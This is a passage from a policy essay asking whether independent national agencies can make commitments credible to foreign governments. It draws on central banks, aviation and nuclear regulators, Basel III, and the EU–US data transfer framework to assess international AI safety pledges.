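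*The Credibility Premium* (Alter, Bersch and colleagues, 2026), a study by IMF economists, estimates how much lenders value central bank independence, using the interest rates that 40 emerging and developing economies pay on five-year debt in their own currencies. Between 2010 and 2020, a legal independence score 0.1 higher was associated with an interest rate 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points lower. The average rate was about 9 percent. On a debt of $100 billion, the difference is $600 million to $700 million a year in interest. It was larger in countries with an inflation target, which gives investors a number to check the bank against.

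This is limited evidence about foreigners for two reasons. Domestic banks and pension funds also buy these bonds, so the estimate mixes foreign and local opinion. The effect also disappeared during global crises, when investors repriced everything at once and paid little attention to differences between institutions. That matters for an AI pledge, which would be tested most in a crisis.

Biagio Bossone, an adviser to central banks, argues in OMFIF's *Central bank credibility* that professional investors are the audience that counts. Surveys show that households judge inflation by petrol and grocery prices, and many people cannot name their central bank's target. Investors follow the bank closely, and when they doubt it, borrowing costs rise and the currency weakens, which raises import prices. If he is right, an institution can be credible without the general public knowing much about it.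 This could also hold for AI safety pledges, whose audience would be a few hundred officials and intelligence analysts in each foreign capital.

Governments put this sort of credibility at risk quite often. Jung and colleagues cite Carola Binder's study of 118 central banks in the 2010s, which found that about a tenth faced political pressure in an average year, including banks with strong legal protection. Jung and colleagues' own statistics show no clear effect of governor turnover on money growth, but a count of departures mixes retirements with sackings. Alter and colleagues cite work by Bolhuis and others that isolates politically motivated changes of governor and finds that they raised both actual and expected inflation. A foreign observer judging an agency by its staff turnover therefore needs to know why people left.

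Turkey is the clearest recent example. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who held that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The third, Naci Ağbal, lost his job two days after raising the main interest rate to 19 percent. When markets reopened after the weekend, the lira fell by as much as 15 percent against the dollar. His successor cut the rate to 14 percent by the end of the year while inflation was rising, and in 2022 inflation passed 80 percent. Energy prices pushed up inflation almost everywhere that year, but in most rich countries it peaked at around 10 percent. Throughout, price stability remained the bank's main goal in law.

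In the United States, the reactions have been much smaller. In April 2025 President Trump called for the departure of Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, who had declined to cut interest rates as fast as Trump wanted. On 21 April, after Trump criticized Powell again, American shares fell by more than 2 percent, the dollar reached a three-year low and long-term interest rates rose. Trump's new tariffs were upsetting markets in the same weeks, so nobody can say how much of the reaction was due to his pressure on the Fed.

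A cleaner test came on 16 July 2025, when news outlets reported that Trump was likely to dismiss Powell soon. The dollar fell by about 1 percent and the interest rate on thirty-year government bonds rose above 5 percent. Trump then said a dismissal was highly unlikely, and most of the movement reversed within hours. In August he announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations about her mortgages, which she denied. Short-term interest rates fell slightly and long-term rates rose slightly, which is consistent with investors expecting a less independent Fed to cut rates now and let inflation rise later. Cook sued, and the courts let her keep working while the case continued.

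In January 2026 Powell disclosed that federal prosecutors had served the Fed with subpoenas over his testimony about building renovations, and called this a pretext for pressuring the Fed on interest rates. Share prices barely moved the next day. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that vets Fed nominees, said he would oppose any nominee until the matter was resolved. The committee was so closely divided that his vote could stall a nomination, making him a veto player from the president's own party.

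The small reactions may mean that investors expected the courts, the Senate and the Fed's other policymakers to protect its independence, or that they expected no great harm if those protections failed. Prices alone are not enough to tell which, though the jump on 16 July suggests that an actual dismissal would have done considerable harm.

### Lenders and rival governments

A lender who doubts a government's promise can charge more interest. Suppose an investor sees a one in ten chance that a government will take over its central bank, and expects inflation to run ten points above target if it does. One extra percentage point of interest covers the expected loss, so the loan goes ahead. The investor can also spread money across forty countries and sell within minutes of bad news.

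A government deciding whether to accept a joint limit on AI has no interest rate to raise. In the toy calculation used earlier, each side gains 3 a year if both keep a limit and 1 if neither does. Suppose that a government which keeps the limit while its rival breaks it loses 50, because it falls behind militarily in a way that it cannot quickly repair. If q is the chance that the rival breaks the limit, then joining beats staying out only if

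3(1 − q) − 50q > 1

which requires q to be below about 4 percent. The investor was happy to lend at 10 percent. If being left behind costs nothing beyond the lost gain, as in the original version, the government should join at any q below two-thirds. So the same domestic agency might be credible enough for a government that thinks it could catch up within months and useless to one that expects to lose for good.

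A government could come closer to the lender's position by accepting a limit in small, easily reversed steps. It would then risk only a little at a time, as an investor does with one bond among many.

Foreign lenders also benefit from allies inside the borrowing country. Inflation hurts domestic savers, pensioners and banks as well as foreign bondholders, so people with votes and lawyers protect foreign lenders too when they defend their own interests. A compute cap would also have some domestic defenders, since a public worried about AI accidents wants limits for its own safety. But the harm from a secret military training run would fall mostly on people abroad, and there might be hardly anyone at home with a reason to expose it.

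Rivals may not want each other's promises to be believed. Poast (2015) argues in *Central banks at war* that central banks play the key role in reducing what governments pay to borrow for war. Lenders benefit when they can trust a state to repay its debts, but that state's enemies then face a better-funded army.

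## When foreign governments rely on another country's regulator

Governments already rely on regulators they do not control. A transport ministry lets a foreign aircraft land because officials in another country have certified it as safe, and a police unit sends a foreign counterpart the names of suspects. These governments entrust lives or secrets to another country's officials, which is closer to the trust an AI safety agency would need than the trust involved in buying a bond.

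### Aircraft certificates

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, obliges countries to accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the issuing country's requirements meet minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes those standards, and since 1999 its auditors have checked whether national authorities can enforce them. The auditors review a country's aviation law, how it trains its inspectors and how it responds to the problems those inspectors find. ICAO publishes each country's scores, and other governments act on them.

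In early 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious gaps in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Within weeks, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and that autumn the Thai government replaced its aviation department with a new authority. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks foreign regulators itself, and airlines from countries that fail cannot add flights to the United States. The FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

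The FAA itself had little to fear from such checks, because it had the longest record and the most experience, and for decades other regulators largely accepted its judgement of American aircraft. That changed after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight-control system called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

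China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and European regulators did so a day later. The FAA, which knew the aircraft best, still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding, but it grounded the aircraft the next day.

The FAA then asked foreign regulators to examine its work. The panel included nine foreign authorities, among them China's and the European Union's, alongside experts from the FAA and NASA (Bellamy 2019). Its report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the FAA had followed outdated procedures and lacked the staff and expertise to oversee MCAS, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. The panel also found that the FAA had left too many decisions to Boeing without proper oversight, though the panel thought such delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed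 closely involved (AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the passage). Foreign governments had therefore relied on a regulator that was itself relying on the manufacturer. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, congressional staff added that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the international regulators' findings a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. The effects lasted for years. European regulators told the FAA in April 2019 that they would approve Boeing's design changes themselves. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly in November 2020, and Canada and the EU followed in January 2021 after their own reviews. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

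The FAA was never well insulated from politicians, since it belongs to the Department of Transportation and the president appoints its head. Foreign governments trusted it because of its record and expertise, and because they could inspect the same aircraft themselves. It lost that trust because of regulatory capture and thin staffing, which stronger protection from the president would not have prevented. An AI agency that relied on developers to test their own models could lose foreign trust in the same way, even if its head were protected from dismissal.

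### Financial intelligence

In financial intelligence, foreign partners have made independence a condition of dealing with a regulator. Banks report suspicious payments to a financial intelligence unit, a government office that analyses the reports and passes leads to the police. Because dirty money crosses borders, these units exchange information through the Egmont Group, a network founded in 1995 that had 159 members by 2018. A unit that shares a file needs to know that the recipient will not leak it to a newspaper or a minister. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, therefore requires the units to be independent, as BusinessDay noted in its coverage of the Nigerian case.

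Nigeria's financial intelligence unit had been part of the country's anti-corruption agency, the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, since 2004, according to the Nigerian law firm AELEX. The Egmont Group complained that confidential intelligence kept leaking to the media. It asked that the unit be made independent of the commission, given a proper legal basis and moved to separate premises, as Nairametrics reported in *Egmont Group lifts suspension on Nigeria* (2018). The group's members suspended the unit at a meeting in Macao in July 2017. Nigeria had until January 2018 to make the unit autonomous by law or be expelled, according to TheCable's *Buhari's anti-graft war suffers massive setback as Egmont Group suspends Nigeria*. Expulsion would have cut Nigeria off from the intelligence of 153 other countries and made it harder to recover stolen money held abroad, which mattered to President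 Buhari, who had campaigned against corruption.

Shortly before the deadline, the head of the anti-corruption commission told the Senate that the unit was now independent of it, according to Adigun. But Egmont had asked for a law, and Nigeria had not passed one. The deadline passed without an expulsion. *Nigeria is just about avoiding Egmont group expulsion* (Owoeye, 2018) reported that the Senate approved the final text of the bill in March 2018. The new act made the unit an autonomous body housed in the central bank. In September, after Nigeria had submitted the law, a fact-finding team from Egmont visited the unit unannounced.

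The Egmont Group (2018) lifted the suspension later that month, at a meeting in Sydney. It suspended El Salvador's unit at the same meeting. Members acknowledged the effort to fix the problem through legislation, but concluded that the unit's independence "cannot be assured."

The timing suggests that the suspension did much to bring about the Nigerian law. Egmont also looked beyond the text of the law, which matters because politicians don't always follow the statute, as Cukierman and colleagues found with central banks. But Nigeria's government gave up little by complying. It moved one office out of another and in return kept access to information it wanted. A government gives up much more when it lets an agency refuse its military a training run. Egmont's partners could also see the failure themselves, because leaked intelligence appears in newspapers.

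### Nuclear safety

A reactor accident can contaminate neighbouring countries, so governments have an interest in one another's nuclear regulators. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires each member to keep an "effective separation" between its regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Members write reports on their own compliance and question one another about them at meetings every three years. The treaty has no penalties for breaking it. Countries can also invite the International Atomic Energy Agency to send a team of foreign regulators to review their own regulator.

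Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. An IAEA team that visited in 2007 judged the regulator independent in practice and suggested that the law could make this clearer. After the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators, and in 2012 Japan set up a separate authority. The 2007 reviewers were experts with official access, but they came by invitation for a short visit, and the arrangement worked much less well than it appeared to them.

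Other countries also had no benefit they could withhold from Japan if they had disliked what they saw. Pressure worked where foreign governments had such a benefit. The European Union required Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close Soviet-designed reactors that it considered unsafe as a condition of membership, and all three did.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been a model for regulators elsewhere. Congress gave its five commissioners staggered five-year terms and allowed the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider the model behind its radiation limits. In June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

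The dismissal of a protected official did not stop Britain from relying more on the commission. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed that each country's regulator could draw on the other's completed reviews of reactor designs, with the aim of finishing new reviews in about two years. If foreign governments valued the commission's insulation highly, they should have started to rely on it less after the dismissal. British officials may have judged that the commission's engineers were as good as ever, and they also wanted new reactors quickly. Because the British regulator still makes its own decisions, it can go back to doing all the work itself.

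### Bank capital and the promise of 2017

Basel III is a more direct test of whether regulators can bind their countries, because regulators made the promise themselves. Bank capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agrees on minimum capital levels so that no country can win business for its banks by letting them operate with too little.

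Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and lower estimates reduce the capital they need. In December 2017 the heads of the central banks and supervisors agreed to limit this reduction. According to BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017), the "output floor" prevents a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what a standard method gives. If the standard method gives $1,000 billion and the bank's models give $600 billion, the bank must use $725 billion. At a requirement of 10 percent, it then needs $72.5 billion of capital instead of $60 billion.

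The new standards were to take effect on 1 January 2022 and be phased in over five years, and the heads expected "full, timely and consistent implementation." The American agencies announced their support in a statement that riskcompliance.biz reposted as *U.S. Banking Agencies Support Conclusion of Reforms to International Capital Standards* (2017). In 2020 the committee postponed the start to 2023 because of the pandemic.

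The United States missed that date too. In July 2023 its agencies proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 16 percent. The proposal went well beyond the international agreement, and it failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). Michael Barr, who had led the work as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gave up that post in February 2025, well before his term in it ended, but stayed on as a governor. He said he wanted to avoid a distracting dispute with the new administration over the post. This looks much like Lohmann's model, in which the official gives way before the government has to overrule anyone.

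His successor, Michelle Bowman, had voted against the 2023 proposal. In March 2026 the agencies published a new one that would cut capital requirements by 4.8 percent for the largest banks, 5.2 percent for the next tier and 7.8 percent for smaller ones, counting related changes to stress tests. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that the Fed's governors voted 6–1 to put it out for comment, with Barr dissenting.

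In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Barr counted more than twenty material departures from Basel III, all of them downwards. The proposal drops the output floor for market risk (the risk of losses from changes in market prices) and makes the standard method a ceiling instead. If a bank's own model produces a higher capital requirement than the standard method, the bank may use the lower number.

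In some other respects, the proposal is less of a breach. Basel III treats a country as compliant if it bans banks' own models altogether, and the largest banks could no longer use theirs for credit risk, according to the Federal Reserve's fact sheet, *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Some existing American requirements are also stricter than the international minimum. Bowman argued that excessive requirements on low-risk activities had restricted credit and pushed business to less regulated lenders. The agencies said in *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (Federal Reserve, 2026) that banks would still hold substantially more capital than before the 2008 crisis. Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* (2026), which opposes the changes, estimates that the ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets would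 fall from 13.4 to about 12.9 percent. That cut is modest, but the Basel agreement was supposed to settle how capital requirements are calculated as well as how much capital banks must hold.

As of early December 2026, nine years after the agreement, the United States still has no final rule. The March proposal set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final version by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

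No president or legislature took the decision away from the Fed. Jerome Powell and two other governors who had supported the 2023 proposal also voted to release the new one, so new appointments explain only part of the change. An insulated agency follows its mandate, and American law requires the Fed to keep American banks sound, not to honor its commitments to the Basel Committee. Delegation could tie the Fed to low inflation because Congress had given it that job. Congress never made the 2017 agreement part of the job, so the Fed was free to change its position.

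### The limits of regulators' networks

Lawyers had argued over this weakness long before. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier's summary of his case for an Opinio Juris symposium, disputed the claim that regulators who cooperate directly with their foreign counterparts were creating an effective system of global governance. Regulators answer to people at home, so he thought their networks do well when countries only need to coordinate and badly when a country gains by not cooperating. A reply on Opinio Juris, *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), defended the networks and listed bank capital first among their achievements. Verdier (2013) noted that the results had been uneven, with detailed rules on bank capital but almost no progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies.

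Members of the Basel Committee grade one another's rules. In December 2014 they graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because it exempted many derivative contracts from one of the committee's requirements. The EU kept the exemption, which suggests that bad grades do little when they have no consequences.

Other countries have instead responded to the American delay by delaying or reconsidering their own rules. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its version of the rules to 2027, citing uncertainty about the United States. In April 2026 Britain was still studying the American and European proposals before settling its rules on banks' market-risk models, according to Devasabai (2026), in *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models*. Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission planned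 to rewrite its market-risk rules to keep a level playing field with the United States. These are plausibly the first steps in the "race to the bottom" that Barr had warned of.

The table compares what partners can do in each field when they stop trusting a regulator.

| Field | Who checks the regulator | What partners can withdraw | Who loses if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO auditors and foreign regulators | Landing rights, acceptance of certificates | Mostly the country that failed |
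| Financial intelligence | Other units, with visits | Shared intelligence | Mostly the country that failed |
| Nuclear safety | Invited foreign experts | Usually nothing | Nobody |
| Bank capital | Other members, by grading | Mainly their own restraint | Everyone |

A European regulator's threat to ground a Boeing is easy to believe because grounding the plane immediately makes its own passengers safer. A threat to loosen capital rules if the Americans do is harder to believe because it would make Europe's own banks less safe. A joint limit on AI is more like bank capital, since the natural response to a rival that abandons the limit is to abandon it too. A partner could retaliate with less harm to itself if it could withhold something else, such as access to its market for the other country's AI products.

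Partners in aviation and financial intelligence also deal with each other constantly. Thousands of flights and information requests give them frequent chances to notice a decline and respond in small ways before a disaster. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, meet formally every three years and may see a serious accident once in a generation.

### What investors made of utility regulators

Investors in telephone networks and power stations, many of them foreign, have also had to decide whether to trust a national regulator. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and Britain. They concluded that private investment depends on limiting the regulator's discretion, limiting changes to the rules, and having courts or other bodies able to enforce both limits, and that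 an independent regulator was not enough without all three.

Jamaica has regulated its telephone company both through a commission with discretion over prices and through a fixed licence. It set up the commission, an American-style one, in 1966. The commission and the company fought over prices, investment lagged, and in 1975 the government bought the company. In the late 1980s the government privatised it again under a licence that guaranteed shareholders a yearly return of 17.5 to 20 percent, with a final appeal to the Privy Council in London. Investment then rose quickly. The rigid licence and the foreign court had reassured investors, which the commission had not done, though Jamaican customers paid for the guaranteed return.

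Later research is more favorable to regulators. John Cubbin and Jon Stern studied electricity in 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. Countries with a regulatory law and better-designed regulators built more generating capacity per person, and the benefit kept growing for more than ten years as regulators gained experience and reputation. Central bank reforms also took a long time to have their full effect. José Luis Guasch examined about a thousand infrastructure contracts in Latin America and found that governments and companies renegotiated 17 percent of them where a regulator already existed and 61 percent where none did. Countries that set up regulators first were probably better governed in other ways too, so the regulator accounts for only part of that gap.

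These gains may not survive a crisis. Argentina created an autonomous gas regulator in 1992, and foreign companies bought into the country's pipelines on the promise of prices calculated in dollars. In January 2002, with the economy collapsing, Congress passed an emergency law that converted those prices to pesos and froze them, and the regulator could not stop it. CMS, an American company with a stake in a pipeline, took Argentina to an international tribunal. The tribunal awarded CMS $133 million in 2005, but Argentina did not settle the award until 2013.

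## The EU–US data agreement: a pledge that rested on independent American agencies

In July 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, decided that Europeans' personal data would be safe with certain companies in the United States. One of its stated reasons was that independent American agencies would enforce the rules. Since then President Trump has dismissed members of two of those agencies, and the US Supreme Court has upheld his power to do so at one of them. The agreement has become a fairly direct test of whether independent agencies can make a promise to foreigners believable.

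### Why European law asks for independent oversight

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), forbids companies to send personal data abroad without a legal basis, so that they can't escape European rules by moving files to a server in another country. The simplest legal basis is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country's safeguards can differ from the EU's, but they must work in practice.

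When it makes this judgement, the Commission must consider whether the country has an independent authority that enforces the rules. The EU's treaties require such an authority within the EU. In Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), the legal scholar Max Noll explains that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in 2011 that data protection authorities must be free of government influence even when they supervise only private companies, because otherwise they could not act impartially. He concludes that a foreign country must have an independent authority to qualify. The GDPR's wording is a little looser. It lists independence among the factors to consider, which gives the Commission some discretion.

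### The rulings of 2015 and 2020

Under the first arrangement, Safe Harbour, set up in 2000, American companies promised to follow privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, punished those that broke the promise. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed how much access American intelligence agencies had to data held by internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook, and his case reached the Court of Justice. In October 2015 the court struck down the Commission's decision approving Safe Harbour, because the Commission had not established that American law limited the government's access to the data or gave Europeans an effective remedy.

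The replacement, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to investigate Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield too, in July 2020. It found that American law allowed more surveillance than was necessary, that nothing protected the ombudsperson from dismissal, and that the ombudsperson could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The court had therefore already treated protection from dismissal as part of what makes a foreign promise good enough.

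Losing the agreement prompted the American government to change its rules. In October 2022 President Biden signed Executive Order 14086, which limited signals intelligence (the interception of communications) and led to a new complaints body with the protections that the ombudsperson had lacked. Nigeria had likewise made its financial intelligence unit autonomous after foreign partners suspended it. In both cases the rules changed after the partners asked for independence and withheld something valuable.

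### What the three American bodies do

Companies join the 2023 EU–US Data Privacy Framework by certifying to the US Department of Commerce each year that they follow the framework's privacy principles. Joining is voluntary, but a company that breaks its public promise is deceiving consumers, so the FTC can investigate it, take it to court and seek fines if it disobeys the resulting order. Few complaints get that far, because the company, a dispute body and an arbitration panel can all deal with them first. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023), the FTC took action in around 22 cases under Privacy Shield, some of them against companies that falsely claimed to belong.

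The Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the Justice Department despite its name, handles complaints about American intelligence agencies. A European who suspects misuse of their data complains to their own country's data protection authority and does not have to show that anyone spied on them. An official in the office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates first. If the complainant or an intelligence agency then asks for a review, three judges with access to classified files decide the case, and their decision binds the agencies. A special advocate, who also sees the files, represents the complainant's interests.

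The complainant gets only a standard reply that the review either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, and never learns which. The reply would be the same whether the court examined every file carefully or approved whatever the agencies did.

The third body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, is meant to make up for that secrecy. It can read classified records, and the attorney general consults it when choosing the court's judges. Biden's order also gave it the job of checking each year whether the court had received the information it needed and whether the agencies had obeyed the court's decisions, and of publishing an unclassified report.

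| Body | Rules that protect its members | Who made the rules | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Seven-year terms; dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | Congress | Trump dismissed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025; the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in June 2026 |
| Oversight Board | Six-year terms; the statute is silent on dismissal | Congress | Trump removed three of the four serving members in January 2025 |
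| Review Court | Four-year renewable terms; dismissal only for misconduct, neglect, incapacity or similar faults | The attorney general, under Biden's order | The rules remain in force |

Each side made its part of the agreement conditional on the other's. The Commission adopted its decision on 10 July 2023, a week after the American intelligence agencies finished updating their procedures. The review court is open only to people from places that the attorney general has designated, and designation depends on how European law protects Americans' data. Under the decision, the Commission must keep monitoring American law, and it may suspend, narrow or repeal the decision if protection falls short or the US government stops cooperating with its checks.

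### From the first removals to the Supreme Court's ruling

In January 2025, within days of returning to office, Trump removed the three Democrats on the Oversight Board. That left one member, too few for a quorum, so the board could no longer do its work. In March he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls Into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026), his notice cited no fault but said that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The statute that the European Commission had relied on still forbade such dismissals, but the Commission left its decision in place.

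Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also sits on the board of France's data protection authority, had already challenged the agreement in the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice. He sued in a personal capacity and argued, among other things, that the review court was not independent. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It found that the review court had sufficient guarantees of independence and that the Oversight Board acts independently when consulted about judges, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Court Upholds the Validity of the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

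By then the board had been unable to function for seven months. The General Court could reach its finding because it judged the Commission's decision on the facts of July 2023. Allioui (2025) points out in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* that the Court of Justice has previously looked at the situation at the time of the case before it. If it does so again, it will take the removals into account. According to SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework* (2025), the General Court also noted that the Commission must keep monitoring the United States and can change or cancel its decision.

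Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds. Two concern the review court: the rules for appointing and dismissing its judges, and its basis in an executive order rather than a law. Another is that American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The last is that Biden's order lets the president secretly add to the list of purposes that justify bulk collection. The United States is a party to the case.

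On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the US Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The same day, noyb, the privacy group Schrems now runs, published *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, in which he called on the Commission to withdraw its decision in an orderly way. The group counted 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision. A day later, noyb wrote to the Commission (*EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision*, 2026) to ask for transition periods, so that companies would not lose their legal basis for transfers overnight, as they had in 2015 and 2020.

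The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, was more cautious. Its chair wrote in a letter of 31 July that independent supervision is one of the key elements of adequacy (Talus 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). She reminded the Commission that its own decision cited the rule against dismissing FTC commissioners without cause. She asked it to "closely assess" whether the ruling affected the framework, but did not ask it to withdraw the decision.

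As of early December 2026, the Commission had not changed its decision. On 19 November, Duball reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that the officials who run the framework on each side had told a conference that the ruling did not threaten it. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the matter was under "ongoing assessment." The Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal, and noyb had not yet filed its promised lawsuit.

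### Whether the basis of the agreement is gone

The argument noyb makes about the FTC is hard to answer. Under the 2011 ruling, an official whom the president can dismiss for disagreeing with him is not independent. The European Commission's decision described the FTC as independent and quoted the rule that no longer applies. Noll agrees that the assumption of independence no longer holds.

Officials say the FTC still does its job. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said that the FTC still has the authority to police companies' commitments. Outside observers disagree about how well it uses that authority. A former head of the FTC's privacy division said the agency had shown no sign of retreating from enforcing privacy commitments, according to Duball's earlier report, *EDPB requests review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework following Trump v. Slaughter*.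 But in *Can the FTC still enforce the EU-US data transfer agreement?*, a statement from TACD, a network of European and American consumer groups, the American lawyer Maria Villegas Bravo said that the agency had scaled back its investigations of technology companies and made several of them a low priority. Even if Greenstein is right about the present, the rule against dismissal was meant to reassure Europeans about future enforcement, and the FTC's record so far can't do that.

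Whether the ruling also undermines the review court is disputed. noyb contends that if the constitution stops Congress from creating an independent executive body, a president cannot create one by order either. Christakis, Propp and Swire, in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*, reply that the ruling concerns limits that Congress imposes on the president, whereas the judges' protection comes from the executive's own rules. Under older Supreme Court decisions, the executive must obey its own regulations until it formally repeals them. The three writers add that the ruling left open the position of judges outside the ordinary courts and kept the protection of lower-ranking officials, among whom they count the review court's judges.

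These three lawyers were defending a design they had suggested in 2022, when many people thought that only an act of Congress would satisfy Europe. They seem to have the stronger argument on the narrow legal point. Oddly, their argument implies that protection a president granted by signature has outlasted protection Congress enacted in 1914.

noyb has a stronger objection, which does not depend on the Supreme Court at all, namely that any president can revoke an executive order. Christakis and colleagues accept that the protection lasts only as long as the rules do. In their view, repealing the regulation would take a public procedure with stated reasons, and the Commission can make its own decision depend on the regulation staying in place. So what Europe has is mostly a guarantee of notice. If the American government wants to control the judges, it must first say so openly, and the Commission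 can then respond.

That guarantee works only if presidents follow their own rules until they repeal them. The removed members of the Oversight Board argue that Trump broke Biden's order by dismissing them without first repealing it. An appeals court paused their case until the Supreme Court decided Slaughter, though Noll thinks that ruling does not settle the case. If the members are right, the executive has already ignored one of its own restraints in the same system that protects the judges.

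The loss of a working Oversight Board may matter more to Europeans than the fate of the FTC, whose court cases against companies are public. The board was supposed to tell people outside the American government whether the review court does its job, which they cannot see for themselves.

### Trust, or too much to lose

The framework has survived all this, but its survival and growth are weak evidence of durable trust. More than 2,800 companies had certified by October 2025 and more than 3,700 by November 2026, an increase of about a third over a period that included the ruling. But certification costs companies little, and many also hold the Commission's standard contractual clauses, ready-made contract terms under which a European exporter can send data abroad without the framework. In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues,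 who are lawyers at the firm Skadden, see a reasonable possibility that the Court of Justice will strike the framework down, and advise clients to review their fallback plans.

The Commission's record fits the trade explanation better. It has found the United States adequate three times since 2000, and the first two decisions ended only when the Court of Justice struck them down in cases that a private citizen had started. In April 2026, before the ruling, the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, said there was "too much at stake" to let the framework slip. Schrems told Duball that the Commission under Ursula von der Leyen wanted to avoid provoking the Trump administration. He opposes the framework, but Skadden's lawyers also expected the Commission not to repeal the decision, because it has long wanted to encourage data flows, and WSGR Data Advisor thought suspension unlikely in the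 current geopolitical climate.

The Egmont Group, the network of financial intelligence units, suspended El Salvador because it could not be sure that the country's unit was independent. The EU had a stronger reason to suspend its data framework with the United States, a ruling from the US Supreme Court, but it has so far only assessed the matter. Suspending El Salvador caused the other units very little trouble, whereas suspending the framework would force thousands of companies and their European customers to change how they send data, and the United States might retaliate.

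But money is not the only explanation. The Commission may sincerely believe that Europeans' data is about as safe as before. American state attorneys general enforce their own privacy laws and do not answer to the president. Klingvall stressed that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework and leaves the limits on surveillance alone, and the two earlier arrangements failed over surveillance. If the Commission does believe this, the FTC's independence never mattered much, and the Commission cited it mainly because the law required it to. That would be a reason to doubt that foreign governments will value an AI agency's independence for its own sake.

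The case is better evidence of why a partner withdraws from an agreement than of why it believes a promise. The condition in European law had force in 2015 and 2020 because a European court that the Commission does not control was willing to apply it. That court did more to improve the American promise than any other independent body. Without the court, the Commission would probably have kept Safe Harbour for much longer.

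### What carries over to AI pledges

An AI safety agreement between allies could run into the same problem. Suppose the EU let American developers release a frontier model in Europe based on tests by an American agency, much as it accepts American aircraft certificates. If a president then took control of the agency, the Commission would have to choose between blocking products that European companies use every day and saying it was still assessing the matter. It would be better for the agreement to set out the consequences in advance, for example by requiring European testing to resume automatically if the agency loses its quorum or a president dismisses its head without cause. The 2023 decision only gave the Commission the power to act, which it has not used.

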